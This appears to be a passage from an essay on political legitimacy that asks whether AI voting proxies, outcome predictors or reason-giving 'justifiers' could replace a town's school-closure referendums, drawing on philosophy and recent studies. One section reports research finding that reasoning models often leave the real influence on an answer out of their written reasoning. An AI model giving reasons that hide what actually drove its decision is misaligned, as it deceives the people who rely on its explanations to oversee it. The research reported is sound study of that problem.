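The town could ask Inés to agree instead of predicting what she would agree to. Before any school question came up, she could appoint an AI proxy and accept its votes as her own. That would be real consent, so Dworkin's complaint about contracts nobody made wouldn't apply. Alternatively, a majority of residents could vote to replace referendums with a predictor for everybody. Inés would be delegating only her own vote, but a majority of 6,000 would also be giving away the votes of the other 4,000.

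### What the proposed proxies may do

Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy* describes "digital twins" that predict how each user would vote on the bills before a parliament. Users volunteer the data, such as questionnaire answers, reading habits and purchases, and can withdraw it at any time. They choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, can switch to another, and can correct their twin when its predictions are wrong.

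Hidalgo thinks people have the means to vote on more questions but lack the time. The Decide Madrid project let residents of a city of millions allocate 30 million euros in one round, yet only a few proposals ever attracted more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo writes that he wants only unofficial, non-binding experiments with the twins, although Lechterman presents the idea as a way to replace politicians. Such experiments would amount to an opinion poll, so the twins would need no authority. But Hidalgo also imagines a "dial" that could give the twins anything from one decision in a million to most decisions, and they would need authority once their votes bound anyone.

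Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would give every citizen an AI agent that votes on every legislative proposal. The owner decides how much freedom it has and can step in to vote herself. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who represents a client's interests and adds expertise the client lacks. An expert agent might vote differently from its owner, so she would need to know whether she had appointed it to vote as she would or to use its expertise to make better decisions.

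The proxy described in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) wouldn't need to consult its owner when her past votes and conversations made her position clear, but would ask her when it was unsure. She could correct its guesses and decide how often it should check with her. However, a proxy that is confident but wrong has no reason to ask. If Inés has always voted for lower taxes, it may confidently predict that she wants the more expensive school closed, even if her children go there.

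Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose a trial among mutual fund investors, whose fund managers normally vote the fund's shares for them. An AI representative would estimate the probability that each investor supports a proposal. Estimated support would be the average of these probabilities, weighted by each investor's share of the fund's money. The fund could split its votes in that proportion or cast them all for the side with more estimated support. Investors would receive notice of each vote and the reasons for it, and could correct their representatives.

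Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. Rounding can reverse the result, as in the virtual vote on self-driving cars, so an investor who agreed to a representative without knowing whether the fund rounded wouldn't know how it would vote with her money.

### People who decline a proxy

None of these proposals has a rule for people who don't want a proxy. The town could let them vote in person, leave them out, or build proxies for them without their consent from whatever data it holds. The website YouCongress tried something like the last option with AI twins of public figures, who could log in and switch theirs off. It removed the twins in September 2025 and now relies on sourced quotations, according to *Tackling Moloch*.

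Letting people vote in person is fairer, but the scenario in AI Frontiers has frequent ballots with hundreds of items. If the town asked 300 questions a year and each took ten minutes, a person would need 50 hours to vote on all of them. Most people without proxies would miss most votes, and everyone else's influence would grow.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make a related point about AI systems that impose other people's values on their users. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily buy it another way. But if people can hardly shop without the assistant, those who set its rules may be coercing them. Similarly, a right to refuse a proxy is worth little if only people with proxies can keep up with the voting.

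In the shareholder case, nearly everyone may stay out. Fulay and colleagues report that only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot by the fund company Vanguard that let them choose a voting policy. Suppose investors who own 2% of a fund appoint AI representatives, and those holding 60% of that share favour a proposal. If the fund casts all its votes with that majority, investors who own 1.2% of the fund decide for the rest. If the manager keeps voting on behalf of those who stayed out, the new system changes very little.

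### Power passing to the designers

Consent would also mean less if it gave power to people Inés had never chosen. Lechterman mentions the objection that AI systems are untrustworthy governors because people can hack and manipulate them. The designers of personal proxies could gain power even without hacking or manipulating them.

Low and Duys explain in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* how this could happen on their own website, Habermolt. If a proxy asks a parent how worried she is about children's mental health online, she will lean towards banning social media for under-15s, but if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online, she will lean against a ban. Whoever designs the interviews can therefore influence thousands of votes, even by accident. Low and Duys also warn that when users never correct a proxy, it stops representing them and reflects the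 firm that built its underlying model. If ten thousand residents each consented to a proxy, they could together give one firm more influence than any of them intended.

Something similar happens when the delegates are human. In liquid democracy, people may vote directly or delegate their votes to someone they trust. The Hoover Institution's *Liquid Democracy* (2025) lists low participation and concentrated votes among its problems in practice, and PolicyEd warns that unaccountable power may gather in a few "superdelegates" even if voters can take their votes back. A firm whose model ran most of the town's proxies would have similar power, even though nobody had knowingly delegated a vote to it.

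Hidalgo responds by proposing a system built like email, with many providers and no central owner. Users would store their own data and let only algorithms they trusted use it. This would help, because Inés could leave a provider she distrusted. He concedes that such systems are harder to update, so faults might take longer to fix.

But having many providers might not produce more varied opinions. Some Habermolt users brought proxies they ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. Low and colleagues found that these proxies' opinions were as similar to one another as those of the site's own proxies. Similar opinions aren't necessarily inaccurate, but these results give no sign that a marketplace would solve the problem.

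Lavi worries about power at an earlier stage, because somebody powerful has to organise the system and then step aside, which people who seek power rarely do. Lavi replies with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that nobody will ever use the model if nobody develops it, and that even a small chance of success is worth pursuing. That may justify the research, but it doesn't give Inés a reason to hand over her vote before someone has solved the problem.

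### Conditions for a transfer of authority

Delegation between people can transfer authority. If Inés authorises an agent to sell her house, the sale binds her even if she would have held out for a better price. An AI proxy's vote might bind her in the same way if her consent met four conditions:

- *Informed*: she knows what the proxy does, how often it is wrong and who can alter it.
- *Specific*: she has authorised it for a definite range of questions and a definite period.
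- *Revocable*: she can end the appointment at no cost and vote in person afterwards.
- *Overridable*: she hears about each vote early enough to change it.

Suppose Tomasz's AI proxy interviews him for half an hour, he authorises it to vote on "all local questions", and he never opens the app again. Four years later, it votes to close Hill School. He could have revoked its authority or overridden its vote, so his consent formally meets those two conditions. But his consent wasn't specific, and whatever he understood at the start, he no longer knows what the proxy is doing on his behalf.

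If the town sent him clear notices, Tomasz can't fairly complain that nobody asked him. But that doesn't mean he decided to close Hill, just as a client who ignores his lawyer's letters hasn't agreed with what they say. A bad house sale mostly hurts the owner who authorised it, whereas Tomasz's vote helps to close a school that other people's children attend. He can waive his own objections but not his neighbours', and they may ask why a program's guess about him should count as much as a citizen's choice.

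Nobody has to pass a test of effort to vote, so a defender can answer that Tomasz might have voted just as thoughtlessly in person, and his neighbours would have had to accept it. But a thoughtless voter still chooses one of the schools, which Tomasz hasn't done, and her neighbours can ask her why she chose it.

He may be a typical user, since few people on Habermolt ever revised an opinion, and they needn't know about most of the discussions their proxies join. Correcting a proxy's memory changes only what it writes afterwards, so its user has to fix earlier opinions by hand, and a more active proxy leaves more of them to fix. In a binding vote, a correction made after the school had closed would be useless. Low and Duys point out, though, that people have little reason to check a proxy when the outcome changes nothing, so more of them might check before a real vote.

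Hidalgo asks whether preferences should have an expiry date. The town could apply this to proxies by having each one abstain unless its owner had renewed it within the past year. If most people behaved like Tomasz, most proxies would lapse, and participation would fall back to the level that proxies were supposed to raise. That loss seems acceptable for binding decisions, because otherwise the town would be counting votes cast for people who may have forgotten that they have a proxy.

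### Votes that nobody may give away

Shareholders have long appointed proxies to vote for them at company meetings. In the United States, the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), limits a proxy to a single annual meeting. Exxon Mobil wanted to let small shareholders leave a standing voting instruction instead. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program* (2025), the company argued that this didn't break the limit, because shareholders could override the instruction by voting in the usual way.

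In September 2025 the SEC's staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement action. Dorsey & Whitney's *Retail Voting Program* (2025) stresses that this relief depends on Exxon's promises. The programme must be free and open to all retail shareholders. They must receive yearly reminders and all the usual meeting documents, and they must be able to leave the programme or override it. Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-Its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025) adds that people who sign up for all matters also get an extra reminder before contested board elections and certain transactions.

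These safeguards nearly meet the four conditions, and the town could copy them. But they don't show that citizens may delegate political votes. A shareholder can sell her shares and the votes attached to them, while citizens may not sell their votes or give them away permanently. Britain lets a voter appoint someone to cast her ballot at the polling station, but she keeps the right to vote.

The ban on giving votes away protects other people as well as the voter. If votes could change hands permanently, one resident could collect enough of them to rule the town, even if every transfer were voluntary. Irrevocable AI proxies would have much the same effect if one firm controlled thousands of them. A revocable proxy is compatible with the ban, as long as residents can take their votes back in practice.

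Letting Inés inspect her proxy's votes also makes it easier for others to buy or coerce them. In a secret ballot, a buyer can't check how someone voted. But if the proxy reports each vote to Inés, she can show the report to a buyer, or her employer can press her to show it. Hidalgo would make each twin's votes visible only to its user, which doesn't prevent this. Lavi argues that people care less about political privacy than they used to, and may not need it once power is widely spread. But secrecy protects the whole town against bought votes, whether or not Inés values her own privacy. The town could let residents cancel a proxy's vote by casting a secret ballot in person, so that a buyer who saw the report couldn't tell whether that vote had counted.

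### A vote to stop voting

Suppose the residents vote by 6,000 to 4,000 to let a predictor settle all school closures for the next 20 years. The 4,000 didn't consent to this, but people who lose ordinary referendums don't consent to the results either, and the town still treats those results as binding. The council could say that this vote was also a referendum, on how the town decides which schools to close.

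Steingrüber and Baum call one difficulty for this argument the *bootstrapping problem*. They are discussing whether the people affected by AI systems should choose the values those systems follow. Any democratic way of choosing needs rules, such as equal votes or discussion that includes everyone. These rules rest on moral assumptions that some of the people affected may reasonably reject, and a procedure that lacks a justification can't justify its results.

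In the town, somebody decided that a simple majority would be enough and that pupils would have no vote. Voting on those rules first would have required rules for that vote, and so on without end. The town also cannot authorise the predictor by having it predict whether residents would approve of its use, because that prediction would settle the matter only if the predictor already had authority.

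Steingrüber and Baum present this as a problem that democrats must address, not as a refutation. It affects every procedure, including the school referendum, so it doesn't show that a predictor is worse, only that the justification has to end with a reason rather than another vote. If majority votes bind the losers because they give everyone equal power over shared decisions, the same reason counts against using one vote to suspend that power for 20 years. If they bind because majorities usually choose well, a majority may choose a predictor, but only while the evidence suggests that it was a good choice.

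The minority also loses more than it would in an ordinary referendum, because it can no longer campaign to win the next vote on a school. Inés could decline to appoint a personal proxy, but she can escape the predictor's decisions only by moving to another town, which is far harder than switching to another AI assistant.

People who join the electorate after it votes to authorise an AI proxy have no say in that decision. If deaths, departures and new arrivals replace 5% of the electorate each year, and newcomers are as likely to leave as anyone else, about 64% of the electorate after 20 years will have joined since the vote.

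A law that makes the predictor hard to abolish takes away later voters' power to decide. If repeal required two thirds of all 10,000 voters, 3,334 residents could keep the predictor against the wishes of the other 6,666. Constitutions also bind later voters, and Lavi thinks personal bots would need constitutional limits because majorities can be manipulated or behave irresponsibly. But a constitution that makes elections hard to abolish preserves later voters' power to decide.

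A majority has a much better claim to authorise a predictor for a short period. The town could require a new referendum every four years, with real votes, and let a simple majority end the arrangement sooner. Residents would lend their power to decide, much as they lend it to a council, and later voters could take it back. Inés would still have to live with decisions made in the meantime, but she could campaign against the predictor and might win.

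### Patients who cannot be asked

Sometimes a person can't give consent when a decision is needed. When a patient loses the capacity to decide about her treatment, relatives or other surrogates often have to decide for her. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, they try to choose what she would have chosen. They often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend using AI to help predict what treatment a patient would want when she can no longer decide for herself. An earlier proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, would compare her with survey respondents of similar age, sex and other characteristics. Critics objected that this ignores her own values. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a language model trained on material such as her interviews,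 emails and health records, ideally with permission she gave while she still could.

Starke and Jox doubt that such a model could understand a patient's reasons, and fear that it might fall back on common opinions from its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that a correct prediction can help even without understanding. A model could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said she would never want to live without being able to communicate. Her family could then judge how much weight to give it. A prototype by other researchers, including Starke and Jox, was up to 70.6% accurate, at least as accurate as human surrogates are typically estimated to be.

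That comparison makes sense only because the patient can't answer. If she were awake, a doctor who consulted the model instead of her would wrong her, even if its predictions were always right, because she is entitled to refuse treatment that everyone expected her to accept. Earp and colleagues propose the tool for patients who have lost capacity, mostly as one source of information alongside surrogates and doctors. The town's residents can answer, so the case for predicting a patient's wishes doesn't extend to them.

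Even a resident who is in a coma on the day of the referendum doesn't need a proxy in the way she needs a decision about her treatment. Her doctors have to do something, and their choice mainly affects her. But the town can hold the referendum without her vote, and a predicted vote would affect everyone else.

AI Frontiers suggests proxies for others who have no vote, such as children, animals and future generations. Future generations can't be asked what they want, so a proxy couldn't act on their instructions. It might still draw attention to their interests, but the people who built it would have to decide what those interests were.

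Earp and colleagues mention another use of the technology, suggested by Ballantyne and Style, that does suit people who can be asked what they want. The model would draft an advance directive, which records a patient's wishes in case she later loses capacity, and she would correct and approve it while she was well. In the town, a proxy could fill in a draft ballot for Inés to read, change if she wanted to and cast herself.

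## Reasons supplied for a decision already made

A justifier decides which school should close and gives residents reasons to accept the decision. It needs neither a forecast of their votes nor their permission. Suppose it closes River School, although most residents would have voted to close Hill. Ruth, whose son goes to River, gets a letter explaining that River has fewer pupils each year and that closing it would save enough to pay for an extra bus, which would keep every journey under 40 minutes. Even if River is the school that ought to close, Ruth can still ask whether good reasons give anyone the authority to close it.

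### Power that people can reasonably accept

Some of the most influential theories of legitimacy are about acceptable reasons, so they seem to support the justifier. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* quotes Rawls's principle that political power is fully proper only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse". Under this kind of standard, a principle must be one that Ruth could reasonably accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains, the standard doesn't require that people consent to the principle or that it be true.

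In Estlund's version, a justification must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. The views he disqualifies in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) include those of people who believe that their race has a right to rule others. A view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund writes that even if the pope had a direct line to God's will, it wouldn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

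Ruth's letter could meet this standard, since any reasonable resident can see why bus journeys and budgets matter. But letting the justifier decide also needs to be justified, and residents can reasonably doubt that it knows best. Estlund thinks expertise doesn't give anyone authority, partly because others may not accept that the experts know better. Even a justifier that is always right is in the same position as a real expert whom people doubt. This objection would disappear if every reasonable resident came to trust the justifier, but that would be hard to achieve, because residents who disagree about which schools should have closed will also disagree about how often it was right.

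Estlund also argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the authority binds people as if they had consented. Perhaps it would be wrong for Ruth to refuse a system that always finds the better school. But his argument requires that the system's value be recognizable from every qualified point of view, so the same doubt arises. He also applies the argument only to authority, not to coercion, so at most it would give Ruth a duty to comply but wouldn't permit the council to lock River's doors.

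Rawls's principle also demands more than a good letter. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) says that those who exercise power must sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient. They must also reasonably think that others could accept those reasons as free and equal citizens, and not through domination or manipulation. If the justifier has no beliefs, the councillors would have to hold the sincere belief themselves, by studying its case and agreeing with it. But if they do that and are free to refuse, they are making the decision and the justifier is only assisting them.

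The justifier might instead write a different letter to each family, stressing taxes in one and the duty to care for children in another. Rawls thinks that giving separate justifications to particular people and groups until everyone has one doesn't provide a public basis for justification. Each letter might be true and persuasive, yet the town would have no common case for the closure that residents could examine and criticise.

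Rawls meant these requirements for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. Closing a school is usually neither, so a defender could say that the council owes Ruth less than they demand for one closure. But letting a justifier make all such decisions would change who governs the town, which is much closer to the questions Rawls had in mind.

### Four claims about reasons

The claim that the justifier has acceptable reasons for closing River could mean any of four things:

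- Good reasons *exist*, whether or not anyone has found them.
- Someone has *stated* them.
- They *moved* the decision, so that without them it might have gone the other way.
- They *persuaded* the residents.

Any of these can be true when some of the others are false. If the council closes River because a developer wants the land, and then cites the savings, it has stated a good reason, but that wasn't why it made the decision. If it closes River to save money but tells nobody why, its actual reason goes unstated. A false story about asbestos could persuade the whole town without being a good reason.

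The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes a view on which a law is publicly justified when people have sufficient reason to endorse it. The reasons only have to exist, so the justifier can meet this standard, but so can the council that acted for the developer. Residents would have sufficient reason to endorse the closure and still have good grounds to complain about how the council used its power.

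### Judging an AI judge by its opinions

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that stating persuasive reasons is enough, at least for a judge. In his test, an AI program and, say, ten judges of average ability write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program persuades the panel at least as often as the average human does, Volokh would let it decide cases, provided it is also secure against hacking.

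The program he imagines writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, then picks the result whose opinion is most persuasive. If its best case for closing Hill would persuade 62% of evaluators and its best case for closing River would persuade 71%, it chooses to close River.

Volokh evaluates opinions by their persuasiveness because experts disagree about which decisions are correct, fair or wise. An evaluator who is persuaded by an opinion has concluded that its result is right by her own standard. For questions of fact, such as whether a witness is lying, he would instead use test cases in which the testers already know the truth.

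He says an AI judge should give reasons that support its decision, but those reasons need not explain how it reached the decision. He thinks human judges are often no better, because people react first and then look for an explanation that will persuade others. He doesn't care what produced the opinions if they are sound.

In Volokh's design, the program writes the reasons before it chooses the result, so the reasons do affect the decision. But their effect depends on how persuasive they are, which isn't the same as their merit. Volokh says we would condemn a judge who chose the result most likely to persuade voters so that she could win re-election, but he points out that an AI judge has no career to advance and no real views to betray. It would also have to persuade a panel with decades of experience resisting manipulation. The panel is a reasonable safeguard for a court, but most of the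 town's residents have no such experience, so a justifier built to persuade them would be much more like the judge seeking re-election.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the wording of the law, must welcome AI judges once they interpret texts better than human judges. He imagines a new republic in which human legislators write the laws and a language model called "Judge.AI" applies them, so people still make the collective decisions. The justifier would take over the legislators' work too, and no statute settles which school ought to close.

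### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they rule exactly as good human judges would. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle and all the laws of physics, and can therefore predict the ink marks on any future ruling. He also imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts the wording of any future text from the statistical patterns in all existing ones. Each lives in a universe where its method never fails, and people there let it replace their judges.

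Suppose the ruling is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can truthfully say only that, given how the particles were arranged, the court's printer would have printed this ruling if a human had been the judge. The monster can say only that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others. Neither has told Tom why he *ought* to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably walk away "with a chuckle". A judge who said "because there is a rule" would be giving the right kind of answer, even if the rule was bad. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody expects a forecast to rest on reasons about what people ought to do.

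The monster's ruling contains legal arguments, because it matches the human judge's ruling word for word. But the monster didn't reach its ruling because of those arguments, and an onlooker could have defended the ruling equally well afterwards. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that some cases have no right answer until a court decides them. The result is then right partly because it came from a process that people can defend in advance, and he thinks they can better defend deciding by reasons than by correlations. A human judge could review each case from scratch, but that would make the AI's ruling redundant. An overworked judge might instead just approve the AI's ruling.

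This objection is stronger against the court than against the result. If Tom borrowed ten shillings, he owes them whatever methods the monster uses, and a ruling that reminds him of the loan gives him a good reason to pay. But he can still dispute the monster's standing to order him to. Similarly, Ruth may finish her letter convinced that River ought to close and still deny that the justifier was entitled to make that decision.

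### Whether AI reasoning is only correlation

The argument applies to real AI systems only if they work like the monster. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that they all produce their outputs from statistical correlations, and that an AI system that "decides" something is really predicting what people would regard as correct. His example is a system that moderates social media by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag. He sets aside artificial general intelligence with a mind of its own as science fiction.

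This accurately describes a system that predicts people's judgments, but it may not describe one that justifies decisions. Developers train AI models to imitate people, but they also reward them for answers that a program can check, such as a valid proof or code that runs, regardless of what people would have said. A program can't check which school ought to close, but this kind of training shows that AI systems can learn to do more than predict human approval.

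How a system learned also doesn't settle what it does now. A child may start by memorising which answers earn a tick and end up able to add. Ebrahimi Afrouzi similarly says that human judges don't reason at the level of neurons, so facts about neurons don't show that judges lack reasons. He thinks AI is different because its statistical processes, which reduce to activity in its circuits, are already its higher level. But critics of his premise would argue that some AI systems may also apply rules at a higher level.

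One way to find out is to change the facts. If the justifier closed River because of the extra bus, it should reconsider when told that the town can't find a driver, but changing the parents' surnames should make no difference. If it responds correctly in thousands of unfamiliar cases like this, we have about as much reason to say it applies a rule about journey times as we would for a clerk. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the clerk treats the rule as a reason, while the system only behaves as if it does. But he says that mechanical rule-following is enough for a human judge and that his argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious or understand what they write, so he has little basis for distinguishing the system from the clerk.

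His premise is true of the monster because he stipulates it, but he hasn't shown that it is true of every AI system. A narrower objection still holds. If the stated reasons didn't influence the decision, they can't show that anyone decided on the basis of reasons. Researchers have to find out for each system whether the stated reasons influenced the decision.

### From one judge to many voters

Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers juries the most serious difficulty for his view. Jurors may vote to convict for different reasons, and they keep their discussions secret, so the verdict comes with no rationale. He suggests juries may not need a rationale because they decide only questions of fact, or that it may be enough for each juror to have her own reasons. He isn't sure either reply works, and allows that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

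The school referendum raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. None of the 5,200 people who would vote to close Hill has to give a reason, and some of them would have bad ones. If every legitimate decision needed a shared rationale, no secret ballot could be legitimate. The requirement is more plausible for people who decide on behalf of others, such as judges and councillors. Voters can defend the result by citing their equal share of power over it. The justifier has no votes behind it, so its legitimacy depends much more on its reasons.

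Nor can it borrow legitimacy from reasons that a majority accepts. Suppose the members of a citizens' assembly agree that Hill should close only if its roof is beyond repair *and* River has room for its pupils. They hold these views:

| Members | Hill's roof is beyond repair | River has room | Close Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |

Two thirds of the members think the roof is beyond repair, and two thirds think River has room, but two thirds oppose closing Hill. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*. A justifier could close Hill and cite two claims that most members accept, even though most members would have voted against closing it.

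### Deriving a result from principles

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument doesn't cover software that reaches its conclusions by logic. Boixel and Endriss (2020) describe such software in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*. Given a set of ballots and an outcome, the software looks for general principles of voting, or *axioms*, that rule out every other outcome. It also finds the specific applications of those axioms that prove this, so that people can follow the argument.

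For example, suppose a committee of nine must decide what to do with an empty school building. The members rank the options like this:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clinic | Library | Sale |
| 2 | Library | Sale | Clinic |
| 2 | Sale | Clinic | Library |
| 2 | Library | Clinic | Sale |
| 1 | Clinic | Library | Sale |

The case for the library has three steps:

1. The first six members form a cycle in which each option has two first places, two second places and two third places. Replacing "clinic" with "library", "library" with "sale" and "sale" with "clinic" throughout gives the same six ballots. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must therefore declare a three-way tie.
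2. Two of the other three members put the library first. A rule that picks any option with a majority of first places must therefore choose the library for this group.
3. If two separate groups have any winners in common, the groups together should choose exactly those winners. The only winner that these two groups share is the library.

The case for the clinic needs only the axiom that an option should win if it beats every other option head to head. The clinic beats both the library and a sale by five votes to four.

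Both arguments are valid and rely on principles that sound fair. Some voting rules satisfy the first argument's axioms and others satisfy the second's axiom, but these nine ballots prove that no rule can satisfy them all.

Members can check each step of a derivation like this without trusting whoever produced it. It can also be fairly short. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) proved in *Explainable Voting* that the number of steps needed to explain a Borda count result grows no faster than the square of the number of options. They suggest using such explanations in virtual democracy, where residents could at least check how the program got from the predicted votes to the result.

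But one axiom produces a clinic and the others produce a library, so an official can pick whichever gives the result they already want. The town could prevent this by choosing its axioms before anyone sees the ballots, just as the head teacher had to assign heads and tails before consulting the machine. The derivation would then determine the decision, but it would still start from people's votes, so it would explain a vote rather than replace it.

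### When reasonable principles disagree

Without any votes, the justifier must rely on moral principles, and these can conflict in the same way. Minimising pupils' total time on buses might favour closing Hill, while putting the poorest pupils first might favour closing River. Rawls accepts that reasonable conceptions of justice sometimes lead to different conclusions. When they do, he thinks citizens should vote for the ordering of political values they sincerely find most reasonable, and that the majority's decision is legitimate even if it isn't correct, but the justifier works without such a vote.

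In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) consider three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting moral judgements from large numbers of people, training models on people's ratings of their answers, and training them to follow a written list of principles. They argue that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree with a system's moral verdict a good reason to accept it, because none shows that the verdict is likely to be right or gives the system political standing to settle the dispute.

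If residents knew that the justifier was always right about morality, they would have a reason to believe its verdicts. The political half of the argument would still hold, because Estlund's point about experts applies to moral experts too. But Schuster and Kilov criticise particular training methods, so they haven't shown that the justifier could never gain the standing it lacks. The town might give it that standing by voting on the list of principles and keeping the power to change it, although the justifier would still decide how to apply the principles when they conflict.

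### What the public must be able to check

So far Ruth has only had to decide whether the reasons in her letter are good. She may also want to know whether they are the real reasons for the decision, and some philosophers think legitimacy depends on her being able to find out. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (2022), Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari use a theory on which decisions by courts and public agencies are legitimate only if they serve the democratic lawmaker's aims and rest on publicly accessible reasons that fit those aims. They argue that decisions made by machine learning fail this test because they come from opaque statistical operations.

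They don't rule out machine learning in public agencies. In their view, it matters whether the system replaces decisions that people used to make for accessible reasons, and whether the institution around it still ensures that someone gives reasons. Their theory assumes that the official serves the aims of a democratic lawmaker, so a justifier that also sets the aims has no legitimacy under it. This applies to replacing the school referendum, even though that might seem less serious than replacing a judge by their standard, because voters never had to explain themselves.

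Seth Lazar defends a similar requirement on different grounds in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those with power over them are using it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful must therefore explain their decisions, and the computer systems they rely on, to the whole community and not just to the people a decision affects.

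This gives Ruth a complaint even if River is the right school to close. Suppose the justifier chose River because its supplier owns land nearby, and River happened to be the better choice anyway. The letter she receives might contain only good reasons, but it would leave out the real one, which she needs to know to judge whether the decision was legitimate. The council has the duty to tell her, and it can't meet that duty by forwarding whatever explanation the justifier writes.

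### Whether models give their real reasons

Researchers can sometimes check whether an AI model's stated reasons are its real ones by planting a reason and seeing whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

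In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a related problem using prompts with no planted cues. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then asked whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models tended to say yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. This happened in about 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in well under 1% for the best reasoning models.

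These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model may do better or worse. They also measured different things, so the low rates in the second study don't cancel the high ones in the first. A model can be consistent and still hide what influenced it. More recent evidence is similar. The debates that Jang and colleagues simulated in 2026 contained many reasons, but in most models those reasons had little effect on how the groups finally split.

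People also misreport their reasons, as Volokh says. But when a councillor does, other councillors and journalists can question her, look for her emails and compare her votes on similar cases. The town would need comparable ways to test the justifier, such as rerunning its decisions with some of the facts changed. A well-written explanation isn't such a test, because a model can write one whether or not it describes what caused the decision.

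### Why agreement proves little

Residents' agreement with the justifier's letters is good evidence for a decision only if they would have been less likely to agree with a bad one, so the justifier's defenders might be wrong to care less about its real reasons once residents agree. Suppose a good case for closing a school persuades residents 90% of the time, and a bad case written by an ordinary official persuades them 30% of the time. Someone who initially thought the case was equally likely to be good or bad should become 75% confident that it is good once residents agree. If a very skilled writer can persuade residents with a bad case 85% of the time, the same agreement should raise that person's confidence only to about 51%.

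*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results compare AI systems with people who are good at persuading, not at resisting persuasion, so they don't show that Volokh's retired judges would fail. But given these results, a town can't treat its residents' agreement as a sign that the justifier's case is sound.

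A letter can persuade people without manipulating them, and may simply explain the facts well. The town could learn more by having the justifier write the best case it can for closing each school, then sending half the residents the case for closing Hill and the other half the case for closing River. If most people in both groups agreed with the letter they got, their agreement would reflect the justifier's skill more than the merits of either closure. If most people in both groups favoured closing River, including those who had read only the case for closing Hill, the council would have much better evidence that residents accept the closure for reasons of their own, but it would also have come close to holding a vote.

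## Whether people accept decisions made by a stand-in

Suppose the council replaces referendums with a predictor and nearly everyone in town is content. That would make the council's work easier, but it wouldn't show that the council has the right to close Hill School because of a forecast. Surveys and experiments measure only whether people think a decision is legitimate, and people can be content with a decision that nobody had the right to impose.

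Public acceptance can still affect whether a stand-in is legitimate. An instrumentalist has to count the damage if angry parents occupy the school or stop paying their taxes. Christiano wants citizens to be able to see that society treats them as equals, so a predictor may well fail his test if most residents think it ignores them. And if half the town refuses to join an assembly because AI runs it, the assembly can't represent the whole town. But acceptance is a poor measure of how good the decisions are. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) points out that a government can solve problems well and still not seem legitimate, partly because the public may never hear what it did.

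### How much authority people would give AI

König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 people in Germany to rate six uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Two were in public administration, two would assist political decisions by informing ministries or members of parliament, and two would replace politicians by making decisions in their place or competing in elections.

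Support fell as the AI gained authority. Routine administrative work was the only use with average support above the midpoint. For uses that would replace politicians, only 10% of respondents scored 3 (neutral) or higher. Support was also rather low for AI that helps prepare political decisions, even when politicians kept the final say.

IE University in Spain has sometimes reported much higher support in its surveys of Europeans. Starke and Lünich (2020) quote its 2019 result in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, and König gives the 2021 result. The later results come from IE University's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections* and *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025).

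| Year | What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Letting an AI make important decisions about running the country | 25% in favour |
| 2021 | Having fewer members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI | About half in favour |
| 2024 | Trusting an AI app to vote for candidates on one's behalf | 34% of people under 35 would |
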